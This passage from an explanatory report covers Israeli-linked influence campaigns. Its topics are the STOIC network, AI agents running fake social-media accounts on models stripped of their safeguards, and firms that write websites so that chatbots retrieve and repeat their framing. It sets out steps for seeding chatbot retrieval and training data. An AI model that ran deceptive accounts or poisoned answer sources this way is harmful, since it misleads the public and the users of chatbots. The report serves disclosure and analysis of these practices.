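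Stoll also complained that the Times had left out Iranian, Russian and Chinese campaigns about the war. JNS's *J’lem pans ‘NYT’ story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress*, by contrast, complained that the newspaper had grouped Israel with those countries. The Times had written that all three, along with North Korea and the United States, were widely believed to back similar efforts, though it did not discuss their campaigns about Gaza. Neither criticism is relevant to whether the ministry hired STOIC. JNS also noted that the story relied on four anonymous sources and on documents the newspaper said it had obtained, which is a better reason for caution.

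### How strong the attribution is

The Times had stronger evidence for the October meetings than for the ministry's order to STOIC. For the meetings, it had invitations, recordings and accounts from three attendees. These show that officials and technologists were discussing online campaigns for Israel, but not that the ministry picked STOIC. The budget figure comes from written messages that reporters saw. Frenkel also described emails and messages from inside the Israeli government about coordinating the campaign. For the order itself, the Times cites the four officials and documents about the operation, but does not say what each document establishes. Readers have to rely on the newspaper's account of all this evidence, whereas reporters in the Team Jorge case had filmed the seller.

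Even so, the attribution is probably right, at least for the American campaign. The four sources had worked in the ministry they accused, and Frenkel said each had confirmed the campaign to her personally. Haaretz reached the same conclusion through its own reporting, though some of its sources may have been the same people. A ministry source told Haaretz that the ministry generally funds both official and unofficial campaigns. The ministry has offered no other explanation of who paid STOIC, but if its denial is true, it may not know.

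It is less clear how far up the decision went. Frenkel said that people across the Israeli government were asking exactly who had given the order and whether anyone more senior knew. The ministry handled only part of Israel's public diplomacy. Israel Hayom (2025) called its share "very minimal" and reported that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had twice rejected Chikli's offer to run the national effort. Even a small share could include a project of this size.

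Many later publications repeat the attribution to the ministry without adding evidence. When DFRLab wrote about the network again in December 2024, it credited the finding about the ministry's funding to the Times, Haaretz and FakeReporter, though FakeReporter's technical evidence linked the network only to STOIC.

### Which posts the ministry may have paid for

Even if the ministry was a client, it may not have ordered everything the network posted. The network also praised the Histadrut union and attacked India's BJP. A ministry for relations with Jews abroad had no obvious reason to want those posts, so STOIC was probably producing them for other clients.

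The ministry may well have ordered the Canadian material too, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the posts aimed at Congress. The officials who spoke to the Times described a campaign aimed at the United States. Haaretz treats the anti-Muslim site United Citizens for Canada as part of the same government operation, but the published evidence ties that site only to STOIC.

The network's subjects are slightly stronger evidence of a link to the ministry. Poulson reports that an American advocacy group working closely with Chikli's ministry had campaigned against Qatari money in universities, one of the network's themes. Another group, publicly listed as a partner of Voices of Israel, had published a letter of solidarity with Israel from Black Democratic politicians, the network's main targets. This overlap could mean that the ministry's open and covert efforts shared a plan. But many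 other supporters of Israel were raising the same subjects, and anyone worried about Democratic votes might have chosen the same audience.

### Reactions in Washington and Ottawa

The Times named three members of Congress as targets: Hakeem Jeffries, Raphael Warnock and Ritchie Torres. None of them answered its questions. After publication, Torres called the people behind the campaign "blathering idiots" and said they needed to be examined for their role, according to PBS. No congressional inquiry is known to have followed.

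Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, wrote that if the report was true, the campaign was "a flagrant violation of American law" and the government should investigate and dismiss everyone involved.

The American law most often mentioned is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). It requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign principals, such as governments, to register with the Justice Department and disclose that work. *The Eighth Front*, a 2026 paper from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that the duty arises when someone acts at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction, to influence the US government. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2024), a senator calls FARA "content-neutral" and notes that it does not require anyone to refrain from particular speech. The duty to register would therefore not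 depend on whether the posts about UNRWA were accurate.

On 24 July 2024, hours before Netanyahu addressed Congress, more than 30 advocacy groups asked President Joe Biden and three departments to investigate the campaign. In their letter, published by the National Iranian American Council (2024), the groups argued that registration under FARA may have been required if Israeli agencies or contractors had engaged people or organisations based in the United States. STOIC is in Tel Aviv, and neither newspaper identified an American subcontractor. The groups also wanted the Federal Election Commission to investigate illegal foreign interference in elections.

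Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesperson, had already declined to discuss the facts, saying only that the United States had clear laws on foreign influence and enforced them vigorously. The Intercept (2024) saw no sign in his answer that the department would investigate. No FARA case over the STOIC network has become public since. The Quincy Institute, which had signed the 2024 letter, reports that Israel has meanwhile spent far more on American firms that do register under FARA.

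Canada's government went further than Washington. Its foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, monitors foreign disinformation through a unit called the Rapid Response Mechanism. Global News' *Canada confirms ‘elements’ of alleged Israeli misinformation campaign targeting politicians* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the unit had corroborated "elements" of the allegations but could not "decisively attribute this network to a state actor". *Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign* (Levitz, Ballingall and Ramzy, 2024) adds that the spokesperson later declined to say which elements. Ottawa nevertheless raised its concerns directly with Israel's government, an unusual step towards a friendly country. Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, called the campaign unacceptable.

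The matter seems to have gone no further. In 2026 the advocacy group Canadians for Peace and Justice in the Middle East included the STOIC network in a report on Israeli interference. When The Grind asked the government about that report for its article *Israel Engaged in Illicit Foreign Interference in Canada*, Public Safety Canada said only that the intelligence service's view of the main perpetrators of foreign interference had not changed.

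### No official finding

As of December 2026, no government, court or auditor is known to have ruled on whether the Diaspora Ministry ordered the campaign, and no Israeli court case or freedom of information release that would settle the question has turned up. The closest Israeli audit, the State Comptroller of Israel's *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), published in July, is about the threat to Israel. Its Hebrew summary (State Comptroller of Israel, 2026) describes foreign actors who pose as locals to hide where their messages come from, a tactic that STOIC's avatars had also used on Americans.

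## Campaigns run by AI agents or written for chatbots, 2025 and 2026

Nobody has published a contract between the Diaspora Ministry and STOIC. The contracts for two later campaigns on Israel's behalf are online because the American firms that ran them, Clock Tower X and Piro, registered under FARA. The firms built websites that seem to have been meant mainly for chatbots.

Only some of this work was covert. An advertisement that names Israel as its sponsor is ordinary publicity. Clock Tower X and Piro disclosed their client to the US Justice Department, though people who see their material in a chatbot's answer may never learn where it came from. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, ran fake accounts that disclosed nothing to their readers. None of the three companies has a known link to STOIC.

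### Accounts run by AI agents

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post, US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed Chinese and Iranian groups and to two private Israeli firms. One of the firms was IntelEye, whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group.

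The operators started with Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They removed the safeguards against creating fake profiles, then connected the models to software that could use social media. An agent of this kind repeatedly reads the screen, chooses an action, types or clicks, and checks the result. Team Jorge had said that it needed one human operator for about every 300 AIMS profiles, but agents can do most of that work. US officials told the Times that this was among the first campaigns in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

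Daniel Adelson (2026) of the Israeli news site ynet points out that OpenAI or Anthropic can block a customer who misuses their models, but no company can switch off a model running on someone else's computers. Investigators also lose a source of evidence, because no outside company can see the requests made to a downloaded model the way OpenAI saw STOIC's requests.

IntelEye built its agents on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agents ran about 1,000 accounts that posted about politics before Israel's 2026 election, both for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but that only about 1,000 were operational. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they had little success.

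These agents skipped the first stage because IntelEye bought its accounts ready-made. Only a small share of the accounts worked, which suggests that accounts the platform hadn't disabled were harder to get than text, which an agent can produce at almost no cost.

Sellek does not deny that IntelEye ran the accounts, but disputes their purpose. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," Sellek said, and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. The accounts posted on both sides, which fits that explanation because a political client would normally want only one. It would also fit a company testing a product before selling it. In either case, the Israelis who read the comments did not know they were part of an experiment.

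In September 2026 FakeReporter described another network, of more than 100 AI-generated profiles that posed as Israelis and boosted Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party led by Itamar Ben-Gvir. The profiles also attacked the party's rivals and some of its allies, according to *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026). Their support for the party is weak evidence that their operators worked for it, and AI may have generated the profiles without agents running them afterwards.

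### How Meta's assessment changed

In May 2024 Meta played down AI's effect on its ability to detect fake networks. By August 2026 it was describing a "technically significant development". Its report, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said malicious operators had built AI into automated systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content "with minimal human intervention".

The two statements don't contradict each other, because the 2024 one was about whether Meta could find the networks and the 2026 one is about how they work. A network can run itself and still be easy to detect, or go undetected and persuade nobody. But Meta no longer treats AI as mainly a faster way to write posts. In late 2025, the company also moved from quarterly to half-yearly threat reports.

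### How generative engine optimization works

Generative engine optimization means writing and placing web content so that AI chatbots will find it and repeat it, whereas fake accounts try to reach people directly. The practice grew out of search engine optimization, which aims to get pages to the top of Google's results. Someone who asks a chatbot may read only its answer, without choosing which page to open as they would with a search engine.

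Web content can reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web, picks out relevant passages and writes an answer from them, often with citations. In training, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, and the model may absorb a claim without keeping a record of its source. CTech notes that influencing what a chatbot retrieves differs from retraining it. A new page can turn up in retrieval soon after publication, but it stops influencing answers once searches no longer find it. Influence through training is slower, because the page has to pass the developer's filters and be used to train a later model, but the effect may last longer.

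Firms that sell this service work roughly as follows:

1. They find out which questions people ask and which sources chatbots use to answer them. Piro advertises a ranked map of Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts, reviews and other pages, scored by how much each affects the answers, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.
2. They write a page for each question, often with the question as its headline. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, says language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* quotes Lee's analysis.
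3. They make the page easy for software to collect. A sitemap lists a site's pages, a file called robots.txt tells web crawlers where they may go, and an llms.txt file offers language models a simplified guide to the site.
4. They test the pages and revise them. Market Brew, a company working on Israel's campaign, built a simulated AI platform to see whether it would pick up the team's content, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, published in April 2026.

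The files in the third step also matter for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, had entered Common Crawl, a huge web archive that AI developers use for training. DFRLab attributes this partly to how the network set up its robots.txt files and sitemaps.

None of these steps requires a false statement, and companies use the same methods to sell ordinary products. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios it was a misconception that anyone could persuade AI systems directly, and that the work was "more about making sure your facts are eligible" to appear in an answer. That describes retrieval fairly but leaves out the advantage of a paid campaign, which is that on a narrow question with few good sources, a client who can pay for dozens of pages may supply much of what the chatbot finds.

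### Clock Tower X

Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for most of its length. Israel hired the firm in September 2025 through Havas, a French advertising group under contract to the Foreign Ministry. The original contract was worth $6 million, and most of it concerned conventional media. Responsible Statecraft reports that at least 80% of the content was to suit Gen Z audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and that the minimum goal was 50 million impressions a month.

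The contract also called for websites that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which fairly clearly means influencing how chatbots present subjects that matter to Israel. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* adds that the client would judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached.

By April 2026 the team had created nine websites. Axios describes one that highlighted Israel's commitment to peace and another about the international consensus that Hamas is a terrorist group. Tests on the simulated platform had shown that AI systems were most likely to pick up well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (July 2026) found more contentious material among the hundreds of posts. One post claimed that most journalists in Gaza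 had links to terrorist organisations, and another cast doubt on the Israeli military's 2024 killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl.

Most of the sites had only a few hundred visitors a month. That would be a failure for an ordinary publicity campaign, but it matters little if the sites were written for chatbots.

Axios reported in April that Israel had paid Clock Tower X $9 million and renewed its contract. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) then set a fee of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. Drop Site News puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) presents that sum as the price of the chatbot project, but the June filing doesn't list a separate amount for chatbot work. It lists every monthly payment as "Digital Advertising" and describes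 a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. Clock Tower X was also sending text messages and buying online advertisements, so the chatbot work may account for only a small part of the money.

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the firm was using the websites to influence search results and chatbots, and defended the work as transparent. The public record partly supports this. A U.S. Department of Justice index lists dozens of items that Clock Tower X filed between May and August 2026, with the State of Israel as the client. FARA also requires a conspicuous notice on material distributed for a foreign principal. But chatbots do not necessarily repeat a web page's notice in their answers, and Responsible Statecraft, summarising Drop Site's tests, reports that they often cited the sites without identifying them as part of an Israeli campaign. The Foreign Ministry did not respond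 to Axios.

### The Hanover Institute

In early August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared, made to look like an American think tank. Politico first reported on it on 14 August, and the Guardian published a longer investigation on 26 August, which +972 Magazine's *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026) summarises. Between 6 and 14 August the site published 124 papers with more than 560,000 words, including 73 papers in two days. None named an author. According to Wullman's *124 reports in nine days* (2026), the institute used res.ai, an online service that analyses how chatbots find sources and is built to get content cited by them.

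People could hardly have written papers averaging 4,500 words at that speed without AI or a very large staff. 404 Media ran three of the papers through Pangram, an AI detector, which classed everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 with another detector, GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but these results fit the pace of publication.

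Nearly all the headlines were questions that someone might type into a chatbot. The papers cited real sources, including UN agencies and human rights groups, and their slant came largely from what they counted as an answer. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict and counting "zero trials and zero convictions". That describes how far the courts have got but doesn't establish whether soldiers or officials committed crimes. A paper on starvation similarly argued that another organisation reaching the same conclusion did not turn that conclusion into a court's finding.

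Netanyahu has promoted the theory that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, but one paper described such funding as a weak explanation. Exceptions like this to the government's line could make the site look more credible to readers and chatbots.

### What the Hanover filings establish

Piro, the company behind Hanover, is a New York media firm co-founded by the film producer Daniel Rosenberg. It registered under FARA on 2 June, two months before the site appeared. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) and the accompanying papers identify the client as Havas Media Germany, acting for LaPam, Israel's government advertising agency. They also name two officials Piro dealt with, Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz.

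The filings are less clear about what Hanover cost. A work order of 30 April set aside $900,000 for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. The order does not mention Hanover or chatbots. The Jerusalem Post found a second order, worth $100,000, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of the Foreign Ministry. The Post dates that order to 20 July, while 404 Media gives 20 June.

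Responsible Statecraft writes that Piro received $900,000 for its work, but the Post notes that the filings show only what the contracts were worth, not whether Israel paid in full or how much went to Hanover. The smaller order looks like the better match for Hanover, since it was for sourced written content and came shortly before the site's launch. If so, Hanover may have cost far less than $900,000, which would make the method easy for other governments and companies to copy.

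The site's account of its funding changed. It first claimed to have no external funding, according to +972 Magazine. By mid-August a small notice at the foot of the page said that Piro had created the institute for the Israeli agency. When the Post examined the site, it described itself as government-funded and declined to call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". The U.S. Department of Justice index shows that Piro had been filing material since 7 August, the day after the first papers appeared, so the truth about the funding was available in Washington while the site was still claiming otherwise.

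Hanover defends leaving its papers unsigned, saying that this is normal for an institutional publisher and that the subject attracts harassment. Rosenberg told Politico that Piro's aim was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation about Israel. But in July Rosenberg had advertised on LinkedIn that Piro knew how to get a client's story into AI models' answers.

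Other countries use similar methods. In the same week as the Guardian's investigation, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake research institute supposedly operating from Israel, according to the Hebrew version of Wullman's story.

### Whether the chatbots' answers changed

Published tests have had mixed results. In April, Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of Clock Tower X's sites, and the answer cited none of the company's sites. Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" but would not release any data.

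Drop Site reached a much stronger conclusion in July. It analysed chatbot queries and training data, and the disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis agreed that the campaign was working. Responsible Statecraft's summary names Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini as having been trained on data from the sites. Training is harder to establish than a citation, which anyone can see. Finding a page in a public archive such as Common Crawl shows that a developer could have used it, but the developer may have removed it before training. Even if the page was kept, one site among billions of pages may have had no noticeable effect on the model's answers.

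There is good evidence that chatbots retrieve Hanover's papers. Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, cited them in answers about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post then asked several chatbots whether the Israeli army was the world's most moral. Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover's site, which was only weeks old, although the question was almost identical to the title of a Hanover paper. Claude and Gemini did not cite Hanover, and Grok used no sources.

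A citation doesn't show that the cited page changed the answer. To find out, researchers could ask the same questions many times, with and without the site among the retrieved pages, and compare the answers. They would also have to vary the wording, since most users won't repeat one of Hanover's headlines.

Israeli officials seem less impressed than Drop Site's experts. According to Wullman's Hebrew story, official sources admit to having spent millions with poor results so far, and the headline describes the effort to influence ChatGPT as a failure. The officials and experts may be judging different things, because a chatbot can cite a site without changing anyone's opinion of Israel. In a Pew Research survey cited by Axios, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. The survey did not measure the campaign's effect, and opinion might have fallen further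 without the campaign, but Clock Tower X has published no evidence that it helped.
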